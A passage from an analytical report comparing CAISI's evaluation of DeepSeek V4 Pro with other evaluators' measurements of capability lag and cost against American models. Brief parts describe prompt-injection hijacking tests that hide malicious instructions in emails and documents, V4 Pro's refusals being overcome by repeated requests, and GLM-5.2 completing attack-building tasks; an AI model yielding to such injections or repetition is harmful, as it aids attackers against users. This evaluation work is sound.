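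CAISI preserved V4 Pro's reasoning, so this fault shouldn't apply. But OpenAI found it by reading what its model had done, and DeepSeek can't do the same for PortBench because the tasks and the records of V4 Pro's attempts aren't public, although the scaffold CAISI used is.

### The scores without the disputed tests

Leaving out the three tests that Brand and Lambert single out shows how much those tests affect V4 Pro's standing. The averages below are calculated from CAISI's table but are not CAISI's own figures, and they weight every benchmark equally.

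| Tests included | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 72 | 77 | 87 |
| Without PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 | 80 | 81 | 89 |
| Without CTF-Archive-Diamond as well | 88 | 87 | 92 |

Without the two non-public tests, V4 Pro scores almost as high as Opus 4.6. Without the cybersecurity test as well, it ties Opus 4.6 and trails GPT-5.5 by 4 points. Weighting the remaining domains equally, as CAISI does, gives a similar result: 84 for V4 Pro, 85 for Opus 4.6 and 89 for GPT-5.5.

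The eight-month lag therefore comes largely from three tests, although averages of this kind don't convert directly into months. On the other six tests, V4 Pro matches a model that was eleven weeks old. An earlier American model may have reached that level first, but it probably wasn't GPT-5, which scored lower than V4 Pro on the four of these tests for which CAISI has published GPT-5's results. Unless changes in CAISI's set-up explain GPT-5's lower scores, the lag on such tests is between two and a half and eight and a half months. The scores are too close to the maximum to narrow that range.

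### Harder tests or narrower ones?

One explanation in CAISI's favour is that the three tests may show the gap because they can still separate the models, while the others have become too easy or too familiar to do so. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that when a benchmark is saturated or contaminated, much of its useful information comes from the few items that are still hard and unexposed. On that view, dropping the three tests removes most of the evidence about where the best models differ, so the near tie on the remaining tests means little. The cybersecurity result suggests that difficulty matters more than secrecy, since that test is public and has the widest gap.

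The other explanation is that the three tests sample narrow skills. American companies may have put more effort into these skills, or their models may get more done within CAISI's token budget. The ARC-AGI-2 result is the least likely of the three to depend on CAISI's set-up, because the ARC Prize Foundation's results point the same way. The PortBench and cybersecurity results both depend on CAISI's agent scaffold and token budget, and nobody else has published V4 Pro's results on either test.

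The evidence favours the first explanation for ARC-AGI-2 and leaves the other two open. Anyone could help to decide fairly cheaply by running V4 Pro, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 on the public projects in *RepoMod-Bench*, which cover eight programming languages, with several scaffolds and budgets. If V4 Pro stayed about 30 points behind GPT-5.5 in every setup, PortBench's result would look like a real difference in skill. If the gap closed with a larger budget, CAISI's limits would be the more likely cause.

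Testing for contamination requires a different experiment, such as running the same models on altered copies of SWE-Bench tasks. A much larger drop for V4 Pro than for Opus 4.6 would mean that V4 Pro's public scores overstate its ability. CAISI could also let another evaluator run PortBench in confidence. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) mentions this arrangement as one way to keep test data private. UK AISI would be an obvious choice because it has already worked with CAISI on testing Kimi K3.

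None of this would settle whether three skills are enough to represent general capability. Answering that question would take hard tests of quite different work, such as legal analysis or long research projects, on which the best models still score well below the maximum.

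## The cost comparison with GPT-5.4 mini

CAISI's third finding is that V4 Pro is more cost-efficient than other models of similar capability, but it compared V4 Pro with only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini. The method was stricter on DeepSeek than it looks, but the result depended heavily on token prices, which DeepSeek changed during the week of testing and several times afterwards.

### How CAISI chose the American model

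GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model to pass CAISI's filter, which excluded models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. The filter excluded GPT-5, which matches V4 Pro in overall capability, possibly because of its price or its lower scores on public benchmarks.

CAISI didn't define "significantly" or list the models it considered. GPT-5.4 mini costs 29 per cent more than V4 Pro for output, so CAISI evidently didn't count a difference of that size as significant. In the price table that Willison compiled on release day, three American models cost less than V4 Pro for both new input and output: GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Flash. If CAISI considered them, it must have judged their performance too weak. Gemini 3 Flash is most worth checking because its prices, $0.50 per million input tokens and $3 per million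 output tokens, were the closest to V4 Pro's, but CAISI's report has no scores for it.

### What a solved task costs

CAISI compared the full cost of a task, which can differ a lot from what token prices suggest. For example, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Anthropic's Mythos costs five times as much per token as Opus but makes up much of the difference by solving the same problem with fewer tokens. For each benchmark, CAISI compared the average cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini on the tasks that both had solved.

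The cost comparison covers seven of the nine benchmarks. CAISI left out PortBench because its cost method can't yet handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2 because of the technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini's run. It calculated costs by applying the developers' list prices to the tokens each model used. These are not the amounts CAISI paid, since it ran V4 Pro on cloud servers of its own choosing.

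| Price per million tokens | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 |

Cached input is text that the service has recently processed and can reuse cheaply. Most of what an agent reads is cached, because it rereads its history at every step. Suppose an agent reads 1 million cached tokens and 50,000 new ones over a task, and writes 20,000.

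V4 Pro: $0.0145 + $0.087 + $0.0696 = $0.17

GPT-5.4 mini: $0.075 + $0.0375 + $0.09 = $0.20

These quantities are realistic for a programming agent. DoiT, a cloud services company, cites an estimate of about 1 million input tokens and 40,000 output tokens for a 50-step session.

V4 Pro has the lower price for cached input and output, and GPT-5.4 mini has the lower price for new input. If both use the same number of tokens, V4 Pro is cheaper whenever

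1.02 × output + 0.06 × cached input > 0.99 × new input

A hard science question is short, so nearly all the cost comes from the model's reasoning, which counts as output. V4 Pro would be about 23 per cent cheaper for such a question. Summarising a long document uses mostly input. Reading 100,000 new tokens and writing 2,000 would cost 18 cents on V4 Pro and 8 cents on GPT-5.4 mini. None of CAISI's seven benchmarks resembles this task. Five consist of short questions and two are agent tasks, so the selection favours V4 Pro on price. Someone who mainly needs a model to read new documents could easily find GPT-5.4 mini cheaper.

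### The result

NIST shows the individual results in a chart. In the text, it states only that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini in five of seven comparisons, and that the results ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive.

On a test of short questions, V4 Pro would be 23 per cent cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini if both used the same number of tokens, so prices alone can't explain either extreme. V4 Pro would have to generate about 39 per cent fewer tokens than GPT-5.4 mini to be 53 per cent cheaper on such a test, and about 82 per cent more to be 41 per cent more expensive. On the agent tasks, the mix of new and cached input could also account for large differences.

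Across the seven benchmarks, the lowest published cost ratio is 0.47 and the highest is 1.41. Four of the others must lie between 0.47 and 1, and the fifth between 1 and 1.41. The average ratio is therefore between 0.68 and 1.04, so V4 Pro was between 32 per cent cheaper and 4 per cent more expensive on average. "Usually cheaper" is a fair description, but the advantage at these prices may have been small.

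The comparison also covers some benchmarks better than others. Each model solved about 32 per cent of CTF-Archive-Diamond, so at most a third of its challenges could count towards the comparison, and those are probably the easier ones. The actual number is lower because CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of the set. On OTIS-AIME, the problems that both models solved must make up at least 87 per cent of the total.

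### What a stronger model costs

The filter removed every leading American model and left a small one, GPT-5.4 mini. The cheapest comparable model is the right alternative for a buyer satisfied with V4 Pro's level of ability, even if leaving out the leading models can look like a way of avoiding the real competition. That model is also the hardest for DeepSeek to beat on price, and a more expensive American model could have made V4 Pro look far cheaper.

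UK AISI made such a comparison in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On UK AISI's narrower cybersecurity tasks, V4 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.5. On tasks both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28, a 45-fold difference. By July DeepSeek was charging a quarter of the prices CAISI had used. At CAISI's prices, V4 Pro would have cost $1.12 per task, and Opus 4.5 would still have cost 11 times as much.

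UK AISI based these figures on the developers' advertised prices, but it ran V4 Pro through another provider and warns that real computing costs may differ. It also estimated that each attempt at a long simulated attack on a company network, with a limit of 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. These estimates don't account for progress, and V4 Pro got less far through the attack.

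CAISI's and UK AISI's costs per task both leave out failed attempts, which also cost money. An agent that can't find an answer may keep working until its budget runs out. The omission probably matters little when comparing V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, because their success rates are within 7 points of each other on all seven benchmarks. It matters more when one model is much stronger. At their success rates on CTF-Archive-Diamond, V4 Pro would need 3.1 attempts for every challenge solved and GPT-5.5 would need 1.4. If each model's cost per attempt were constant, GPT-5.5's attempts would have to cost more than 2.2 times as much as V4 Pro's for V4 Pro to be cheaper per solved challenge. CAISI hasn't published costs for GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.6.

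Together AI, which sells access to open-weight models and so benefits if they look cheap, did count failures in a later test. It compared the August update, V4 Pro 0813, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. An attempt cost $0.24 with the DeepSeek model and $8.37 with Sol. For every $100 spent, the DeepSeek model solved 261 tasks and Sol solved 9, or about $0.38 and $11 per solved task. Counting failures reduced DeepSeek's cost advantage from 35-fold to about 29-fold. The DeepSeek model also took 35 minutes per attempt, twice as long as Sol.

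On this evidence, V4 Pro is much cheaper than the leading American models for work it can do. Its low price doesn't help with tasks it always fails, because more attempts are useful only if some succeed. A company that needs the hardest programs ported may have to buy a stronger model whatever it costs.

### How the price has changed

On the day CAISI's report came out, developers were paying less for V4 Pro than the list prices CAISI used. According to Quartz (2026), DeepSeek began a 75 per cent discount on V4 Pro in late April, due to end on 5 May, and also cut the price of cached input to a tenth of its previous level. CAISI included the cached-input cut but not the discount.

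The cut in the cached price mattered for agent tasks. At the old price of $0.145 per million tokens, the example task above would have cost $0.30 on V4 Pro, about 50% more than on GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI's cost comparison on the two agent benchmarks could have been much worse for DeepSeek a week earlier.

The discount, by contrast, would have made V4 Pro cheaper on all seven benchmarks, by 65 to 88 per cent, because it cut all three prices to a quarter. It was still sensible for CAISI to use list prices, since the discount was due to end four days after publication. DeepSeek then extended it to 31 May, and announced on 23 May that it would be permanent, as Reuters' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* (2026) reported.

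The lower prices lasted less than three months after that announcement. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro 0813 in August, it introduced separate rates for busy and quiet hours. The company said it wanted to "allocate resources more reasonably", as quoted in Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more*. The busy hours fall within the Chinese working day, so most American daytime use gets the lower rate. The table applies each set of prices to the same example task. The June figures come from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* page, and the September figures come from a later version of that page.

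| Prices per million tokens | New input | Cached input | Output | Example task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro, list prices used by CAISI | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 | $0.17 |
| V4 Pro, June | $0.435 | $0.003625 | $0.87 | $0.04 |
| V4 Pro 0813, September, busy hours | $1.32 | $0.044 | $3.96 | $0.19 |
| V4 Pro 0813, September, quiet hours | $0.66 | $0.022 | $1.98 | $0.09 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, May | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 | $0.20 |

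The August rise increased the busy-hour price of cached input to 12 times its June level, so it raised costs most for agents. Even so, V4 Pro remained far cheaper than Opus 4.5 had been in UK AISI's test. If V4 Pro used the same number of tokens at busy-hour prices, the tasks that had cost $0.28 each would cost between $0.85 and $3.40, depending on how much of the input was cached.

Other companies can download the model, run it and sell access at their own prices. overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts R1 0528 input price, raises V4 Pro input price* (2026), an automated price report, lists the April version at $0.89 for input and $1.51 for output on 29 November on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. It counted 47 price changes in 91 days. Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026) lists the company's flat price for V4 Pro as $0.99 for input and $2.97 for output, with no discount for cached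 text. Both prices are lower than CAISI's, but without that discount the example task would cost $1.10 at Yotta Labs, more than six times CAISI's figure. For agents, how a provider charges for cached text can matter more than its advertised price.

The alternatives have changed as well. OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 per cent during the summer, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek raises API prices amid push for healthier commercialization*. Its successor, GPT-6 Luna, costs $0.10 for new input and $0.50 for output, Yotta Labs reports. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, costs $0.15 and $0.60 in quiet hours, and it beat V4 Pro on most programming and agent tests in DeepSeek's published results. DeepSeek planned to send all V4 Pro requests to this cheaper model from 14 September, but dropped the plan before it took effect. If CAISI applied its filter to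 the models now on sale, it might well select a different American model, and V4 Pro might no longer be the Chinese model to compare it with.

### The opposite result in 2025

In September 2025 CAISI had reached the opposite conclusion about DeepSeek's earlier models, and NIST announced that they cost more to use than comparable American ones. That claim also depended on a single comparison, in which one American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

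V4 Pro's average cost in May was at worst about 4 per cent above GPT-5.4 mini's. NIST's 2025 comparison used different benchmarks and models and may have calculated the average differently, but the change is too large for those differences to be the most likely explanation. DeepSeek had become much more competitive with OpenAI's small models on cost, even at list prices four times what its customers were paying.

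## What other evaluators measured

UK AISI, a second government evaluator, ran its own hacking tests and found that V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which it therefore chose for its cost comparison. That result puts V4 Pro five months behind the American frontier, compared with eight months in CAISI's evaluation. Other groups' recent figures range from about four months to ten, partly because they tested different things and partly because they define the lag differently.

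### UK AISI's hacking tests

The tasks cover finding and exploiting software flaws, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), attacks on websites, and cryptography. UK AISI sorts them by the experience a person would need to solve them. Of the 70 tasks, 18 are for someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 for an expert with more than ten. Each model attempted every task five times, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and UK AISI compared the average success rates.

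V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released exactly five months earlier. In his newsletter *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Clark places V4 Pro between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 on the same tasks, which would put the lag at five to eight and a half months. Both readings are consistent with CAISI's cybersecurity result, which put V4 Pro 14 points behind Opus 4.6, a stronger model released ten weeks after Opus 4.5.

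V4 Pro did worse on a longer test. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Attacking it takes 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agent starts with a foothold in the network and must carry out the rest of the attack alone. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, V4 Pro did not get as far on average as Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. UK AISI reports broadly consistent results on its other simulated networks.

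V4 Pro's lag on this test is at least seven months. It did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was itself behind the best American models at hacking when it came out, so an earlier American model may have reached V4 Pro's level first. UK AISI's headline range of four to seven months applies only to GLM-5.2, a later Chinese model that did better than V4 Pro.

UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the 70 tasks because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan. The networks have no defenders or defensive software, and the attacker faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, usually in reverse engineering, but repeating the request a few times overcame the refusals.

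UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it expects its results to understate their abilities slightly. It also warns against using the results to draw conclusions about anything other than hacking.

### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI covers much more ground. Its Capabilities Index, or ECI, puts models on a single scale even when they have taken different tests, as CAISI's capability score does, but it works with a model's total score on each benchmark and not with individual tasks. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark:

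expected score = σ(a(C − D))

This is the two-parameter IRT model applied to whole benchmarks, so C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the slope of the benchmark's curve. Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the overlapping results, then scales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

The index gives each benchmark its own slope, so it avoids CAISI's assumption that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. But some of its data comes from developers, who may publish only flattering results. Epoch AI tries to offset this with its own tests and independent leaderboards, and it scores only models with at least four benchmark results.

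An article reports how long GPT-4 led the index, according to Epoch AI. The data behind the article covers models up to mid-June 2026 and includes V4 Pro's score.

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 158.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.4 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.5 |
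| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| **V4 Pro** | 24 April 2026 | 149.7 |
| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 149.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17 March 2026 | 149.0 |

Epoch AI scores V4 Pro 0.3 points below GPT-5, the model CAISI had matched it with. It agrees with CAISI that GPT-5.4 mini is slightly weaker than V4 Pro, and that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are well ahead. This is the best outside support for CAISI's estimate, since it comes from a different statistical model and a different set of tests, although both sets include GPQA-Diamond, OTIS-AIME and ARC-AGI-2.

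On the index, V4 Pro scores 1.7 points below another Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot had released four days earlier, but that gap is well within the margin of error. V4 Pro's interval runs from 146.9 to 156.9, which includes the scores of both OpenAI's o3 from April 2025 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 from April 2026. Much of this uncertainty seems to move all the scores up or down together, as GPT-5's interval is almost the same. Comparisons between two models are therefore more certain than their separate intervals suggest.

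Epoch AI has published two average lags, neither of which includes V4 Pro. In one, Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from 4 to 14 months. The newest models in that data date from December 2025. The 14-month lag was behind GPT-4, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

The other average compares open-weight models from any country with the best closed models between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Epoch AI put that lag at four months. V4 Pro didn't have a score yet, but including it probably wouldn't have changed the lag because Kimi K2.6 was already ahead of it.

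Epoch AI thinks its estimate of a four-month lag may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. Leading American companies also don't always release their best models. The estimate uses a generous test for catching up, counting an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of Epoch AI's recalculations from resampled data. If the test instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag would be six months.

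### Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, published its results on the day of V4 Pro's release. Its *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026) gives V4 Pro 52 points on the Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score. That was 10 more than V3.2 and 2 fewer than Kimi K2.6. The company's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 60 points and both Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 57.

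The company didn't convert the 8-point gap into months, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading American model a year earlier, scored 35. Anthropic had released it 14 months before GPT-5.5, so the top American score rose by about 1.8 points a month. At that rate, 8 points correspond to about four and a half months. The estimate is crude because it uses only two models, and progress may have been faster or slower near V4 Pro's level.

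The gaps were much wider on the hardest tests. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, the three best open-weight models scored between 4 and 12 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 27. On a difficult set of command-line tasks, the same open-weight models scored between 43 and 46 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 61. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro was similarly close behind on most tests and far behind on a few.

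Artificial Analysis also measured a weakness that CAISI's benchmarks don't cover. In a test of factual knowledge, when V4 Pro didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 94 per cent of the time instead of declining to answer. It scored −10 overall, and GPT-5.5 scored +20.

The 52 points can't be compared with scores from later in the year, because Artificial Analysis changes the index. By August the same April model scored 44, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* reports that the updated model, V4 Pro 0813, then scored 53. The update therefore improved the score by about 9 points, although a comparison with the original 52 would suggest a gain of only 1. In October, another version of the index was the first to be based mostly on private data.

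### Users' votes

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), concludes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed". Its evidence is a 2.7 per cent difference on Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the top American model, Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503, and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. DeepSeek's best model at the time, which predated V4 Pro, had 1,424.

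The 39-point difference in Arena's ratings means that users can be expected to prefer the American model's answer about 56 times out of 100. Expressing that difference as 2.7 per cent has no useful meaning because Arena's ratings, like CAISI's capability scores, have an arbitrary zero point. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6 per cent, but no predicted vote would change.

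The leading American model had 1,405 points in February 2025. The top American rating rose 98 points over the next 13 months, or about 7.5 a month. At that pace, 39 points equal roughly five months. The Arena data that Stanford HAI describes as near parity therefore fits a lag like the one UK AISI found.

Arena votes also measure something different from CAISI's tests. Many questions are easy enough for both models to answer well, and the user may then choose based on style. Stanford HAI notes research suggesting that a high Arena ranking may partly reflect adaptation to the site, since companies can test variants of a model and use Arena data to improve its results there.

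### Public tests and private ones

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, examines whether the lag depends on whether a benchmark's questions are public or private. The analysts, who run one of the tests, collected results from 9 public and 8 private benchmarks. They set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 per cent, and measured the time between the first closed model to pass a threshold and the first open-weight model to do so. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

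Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The larger gap on private benchmarks fits the suspicion that their developers train more heavily for public tests, but there are other possible causes. For example, people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the questions, and a badly configured host can make an open-weight model perform worse. CAISI avoided that risk by running V4 Pro itself.

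Few benchmarks include every important model, so the analysis drops a threshold if an untested model would probably have passed it first. The authors used Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to make most of these judgements and overruled it in some cases. Some of the benchmarks classed as private, including ARC-AGI-2, are only partly private.

In the comments, a reader asked what lag the method would give for V4 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 if the ARC Prize Foundation had scored it at 40 or 52 per cent, rather than CAISI's 46. The lag would be about five months for the highest thresholds, which American models first passed in November 2025, and eight or nine months for lower ones. One of the authors agreed. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points on this test, but it was probably no further behind in time than on other tests, because American scores had risen so quickly.

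METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* would offer another check on long tasks, but it had no result for V4 Pro as of 8 May 2026. The latest Chinese model in its list of updates is Kimi K2 Thinking, added in November 2025. A commenter on *How far behind are open models* gives that model's result as 58 minutes, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was then eight months old. METR says it can't test every model, and that open-weight models need a host that runs them correctly and doesn't keep METR's private tasks.

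### Why the lags differ

| Evaluator | What it tested | Compared with | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, published by NIST | V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains | GPT-5, and a trend line | About 8 |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro on 70 short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro on a 32-step simulated attack | Sonnet 4.5, which did better | At least 7 |
| Epoch AI | V4 Pro on a broad index | GPT-5 and later models | 5 to 8.5, calculated from its scores |
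| Artificial Analysis | V4 Pro on a broad index | GPT-5.5, 8 points ahead | About 4.5, calculated from its scores |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | Best American models | 7 on average |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Best closed models | 4 on average, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open-weight models on 17 benchmarks | First closed model past each threshold | 4 to 6 on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
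| Stanford HAI | Best Chinese model on Arena, March 2026 | Opus 4.6, 39 points ahead | About 5, calculated from its ratings |

The same Epoch AI scores give several different lags for V4 Pro, depending on how the lag is defined. One definition, which CAISI also used to match V4 Pro with GPT-5, is the age of the first American model at about the same level. GPT-5 was eight and a half months old when V4 Pro was released.

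Epoch AI instead measures the lag for Chinese models from the last day on which the best American model was no better, ignoring differences of up to one point. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro are both within a point of V4 Pro, so American models didn't clearly pass its level until Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025. By that rule, the lag was five months when V4 Pro was released. Without the one-point allowance, GPT-5's lead of 0.3 points would count, even though it is far smaller than the error in either score, and the lag would return to eight and a half months.

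A trend line gives a less fragile estimate of the lag. According to Epoch AI, the American frontier on this index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. V4 Pro was 8.9 points behind GPT-5.5, or 7.6 months at that pace, which is close to the result from CAISI's own trend lines.

The evaluators also measured the lag at different times. CAISI and UK AISI measured it at V4 Pro's release, when it was shortest. Epoch AI's averages count every day, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better model arrives. If a country's new model is five months behind on release and the country releases nothing better for four months, it is nine months behind by the end and seven on average. Epoch AI's seven-month average is therefore longer than an average over release days alone would be.

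Chinese and open-weight models now lag by about the same amount, because the best open-weight models are nearly all Chinese. *How far behind are open models* found almost the same lag for both groups since July 2024, but a notably longer one for Chinese models before that, when Meta's Llama models were among the best open-weight ones. This helps explain why Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of only three months for open-weight models between January 2023 and October 2025, less than half its figure for Chinese models over nearly the same period.

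The evidence on token budgets is mixed. V4 Pro used 190 million tokens to complete the Intelligence Index, among the most of any model Artificial Analysis had tested, so it should use up CAISI's token budget sooner than most models. However, when UK AISI repeated its short hacking tests with 50 million tokens per task and a larger set of 96 tasks, V4 Pro still matched Opus 4.5. The extra tokens didn't bring it level with a newer model on those tests, though they might on the software tasks that CAISI used.

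The evaluators also disagree about whether the lag is growing. UK AISI found that it had shrunk for hacking. Open-weight models released in most of 2025 were six to ten months behind, while newer ones were four to seven months behind. *How far behind are open models* found that the lag had grown since January 2025. The Decoder saw a widening gap on CAISI's chart but a roughly constant one on the Artificial Analysis index.

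## CAISI's earlier and later measurements of Chinese models

### Was the gap widening?

The Decoder reported that, according to CAISI, the gap between American and Chinese models keeps widening. The text of NIST's page doesn't mention a widening gap, only that the American frontier "tends to lead the PRC [People's Republic of China] frontier by roughly 8 months". The claim of widening is based on the trend lines on CAISI's chart, and readers disagree about whether those lines move apart.

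A gap in points can grow while the lag in months stays the same. If American models gained 30 points a month for a year and 60 a month the next year, and Chinese models followed the same path eight months later, the gap would grow from 240 points to 480.

| | American score | Chinese score | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 12 months | 360 | 120 | 240 | 8 |
| After 24 months | 1080 | 600 | 480 | 8 |

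The gap doubles because progress speeds up, although Chinese models are always eight months behind.

Two straight lines can't produce this pattern. If both rise by 50 points a month and are eight months apart, the gap stays at 400 points. If the Chinese line rises by only 43 points a month, a rough estimate from one reader's notes on CAISI's chart, the gap grows by 7 points a month and the lag by about a month every seven months. If CAISI's straight lines do diverge, the lag was growing too, which a single figure of eight months doesn't show.

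Later in 2026, the same lag in months did correspond to a larger gap in points. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index on which the best closed models had reached about 323 points in June, 337 at the start of September and 368 by 3 December. An open-weight model three months behind in September would have trailed by about 14 points. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was three months behind in December and trailed by 31. The June and September figures may be a little low, because they are the scores of open-weight models that the closed models had matched or beaten.

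The blogger thezvi similarly wrote in July, in *On Kimi K3*, that Chinese developers were fewer months behind than before but that each month now contained more progress. Epoch AI measured an average gap of 8 points for open-weight models in early 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, yet Epoch AI's average lag was four months, partly because it used a generous rule for deciding when a model had caught up.

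### The evaluations of 2025

CAISI's earlier reports don't show whether the lag was growing, because none of them gave it in months. The September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. NIST reported that the best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20 per cent more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity.

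Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI had released on 6 November. CAISI used eight benchmarks in four domains, none of which tested abstract reasoning. It judged K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release but "only a modest improvement" on V3.1, particularly in cybersecurity and mathematics. Those examples are strange, because scores rose most in those two domains. K2 Thinking scored 50.5 per cent on CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test, against 36.7 for V3.1, and 84.3 against 77.6 on OTIS-AIME, a mathematics test. The two models tied at 40 on Cybench, the other cybersecurity test.

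CAISI's table allows a rough estimate of the missing lag. With equal weight for each domain, K2 Thinking averages 69 per cent, Anthropic's Opus 4 averages 71 and GPT-5 averages 78. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, so K2 Thinking was at least five and a half months behind. The lag could be longer, since an earlier American model may have reached the same level.

That estimate can't be compared with the eight-month lag for V4 Pro to show that the gap widened, because CAISI added much harder tests between the two evaluations and used a statistical model instead of a plain average in its May calculation. CAISI has published an overall lag for only two models, V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

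### GLM-5.2

The Beijing company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished assessing it on 8 July and published the results on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). It judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, so the lag was about six months. In cybersecurity, it judged GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6, a lag of a little over four months.

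CAISI tested GLM-5.2 much as it had tested V4 Pro, with the same agent scaffold and token budgets. It ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 that stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its customers. To check that compression hadn't damaged the model, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published results, one in science and one in mathematics. For V4 Pro it had reproduced only the science result.

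Z.ai, like DeepSeek, rated its model higher than CAISI did. It placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability when the models use similar numbers of tokens. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but measured it at 42 per cent on PortBench, against 60 per cent for the older Opus 4.6.

The July report also returned to security, which the May report had left out, and included a DeepSeek V4 model in the comparison. CAISI tried to hijack agents by hiding instructions for four malicious tasks in emails, calendar events or documents. It chose the most effective of 31 public attacks for each model and situation. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software that searches for attacks tailored to each model, and GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. CAISI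 concluded that GLM-5.2 was potentially more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested.

GLM-5.2's refusals were less consistent. It turned down most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused any of ten tasks that required building a working attack. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI measured only what a user can get through prompts, but someone who has downloaded the weights can also alter the model to remove its refusals.

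### A better model or different tests?

GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro have very similar scores on the eight benchmarks used to test both, so the apparent fall in the lag from eight months to six in under two months may not mean that Chinese models were catching up quickly. The scores in the table are percentages, and the last two columns are calculated from CAISI's figures.

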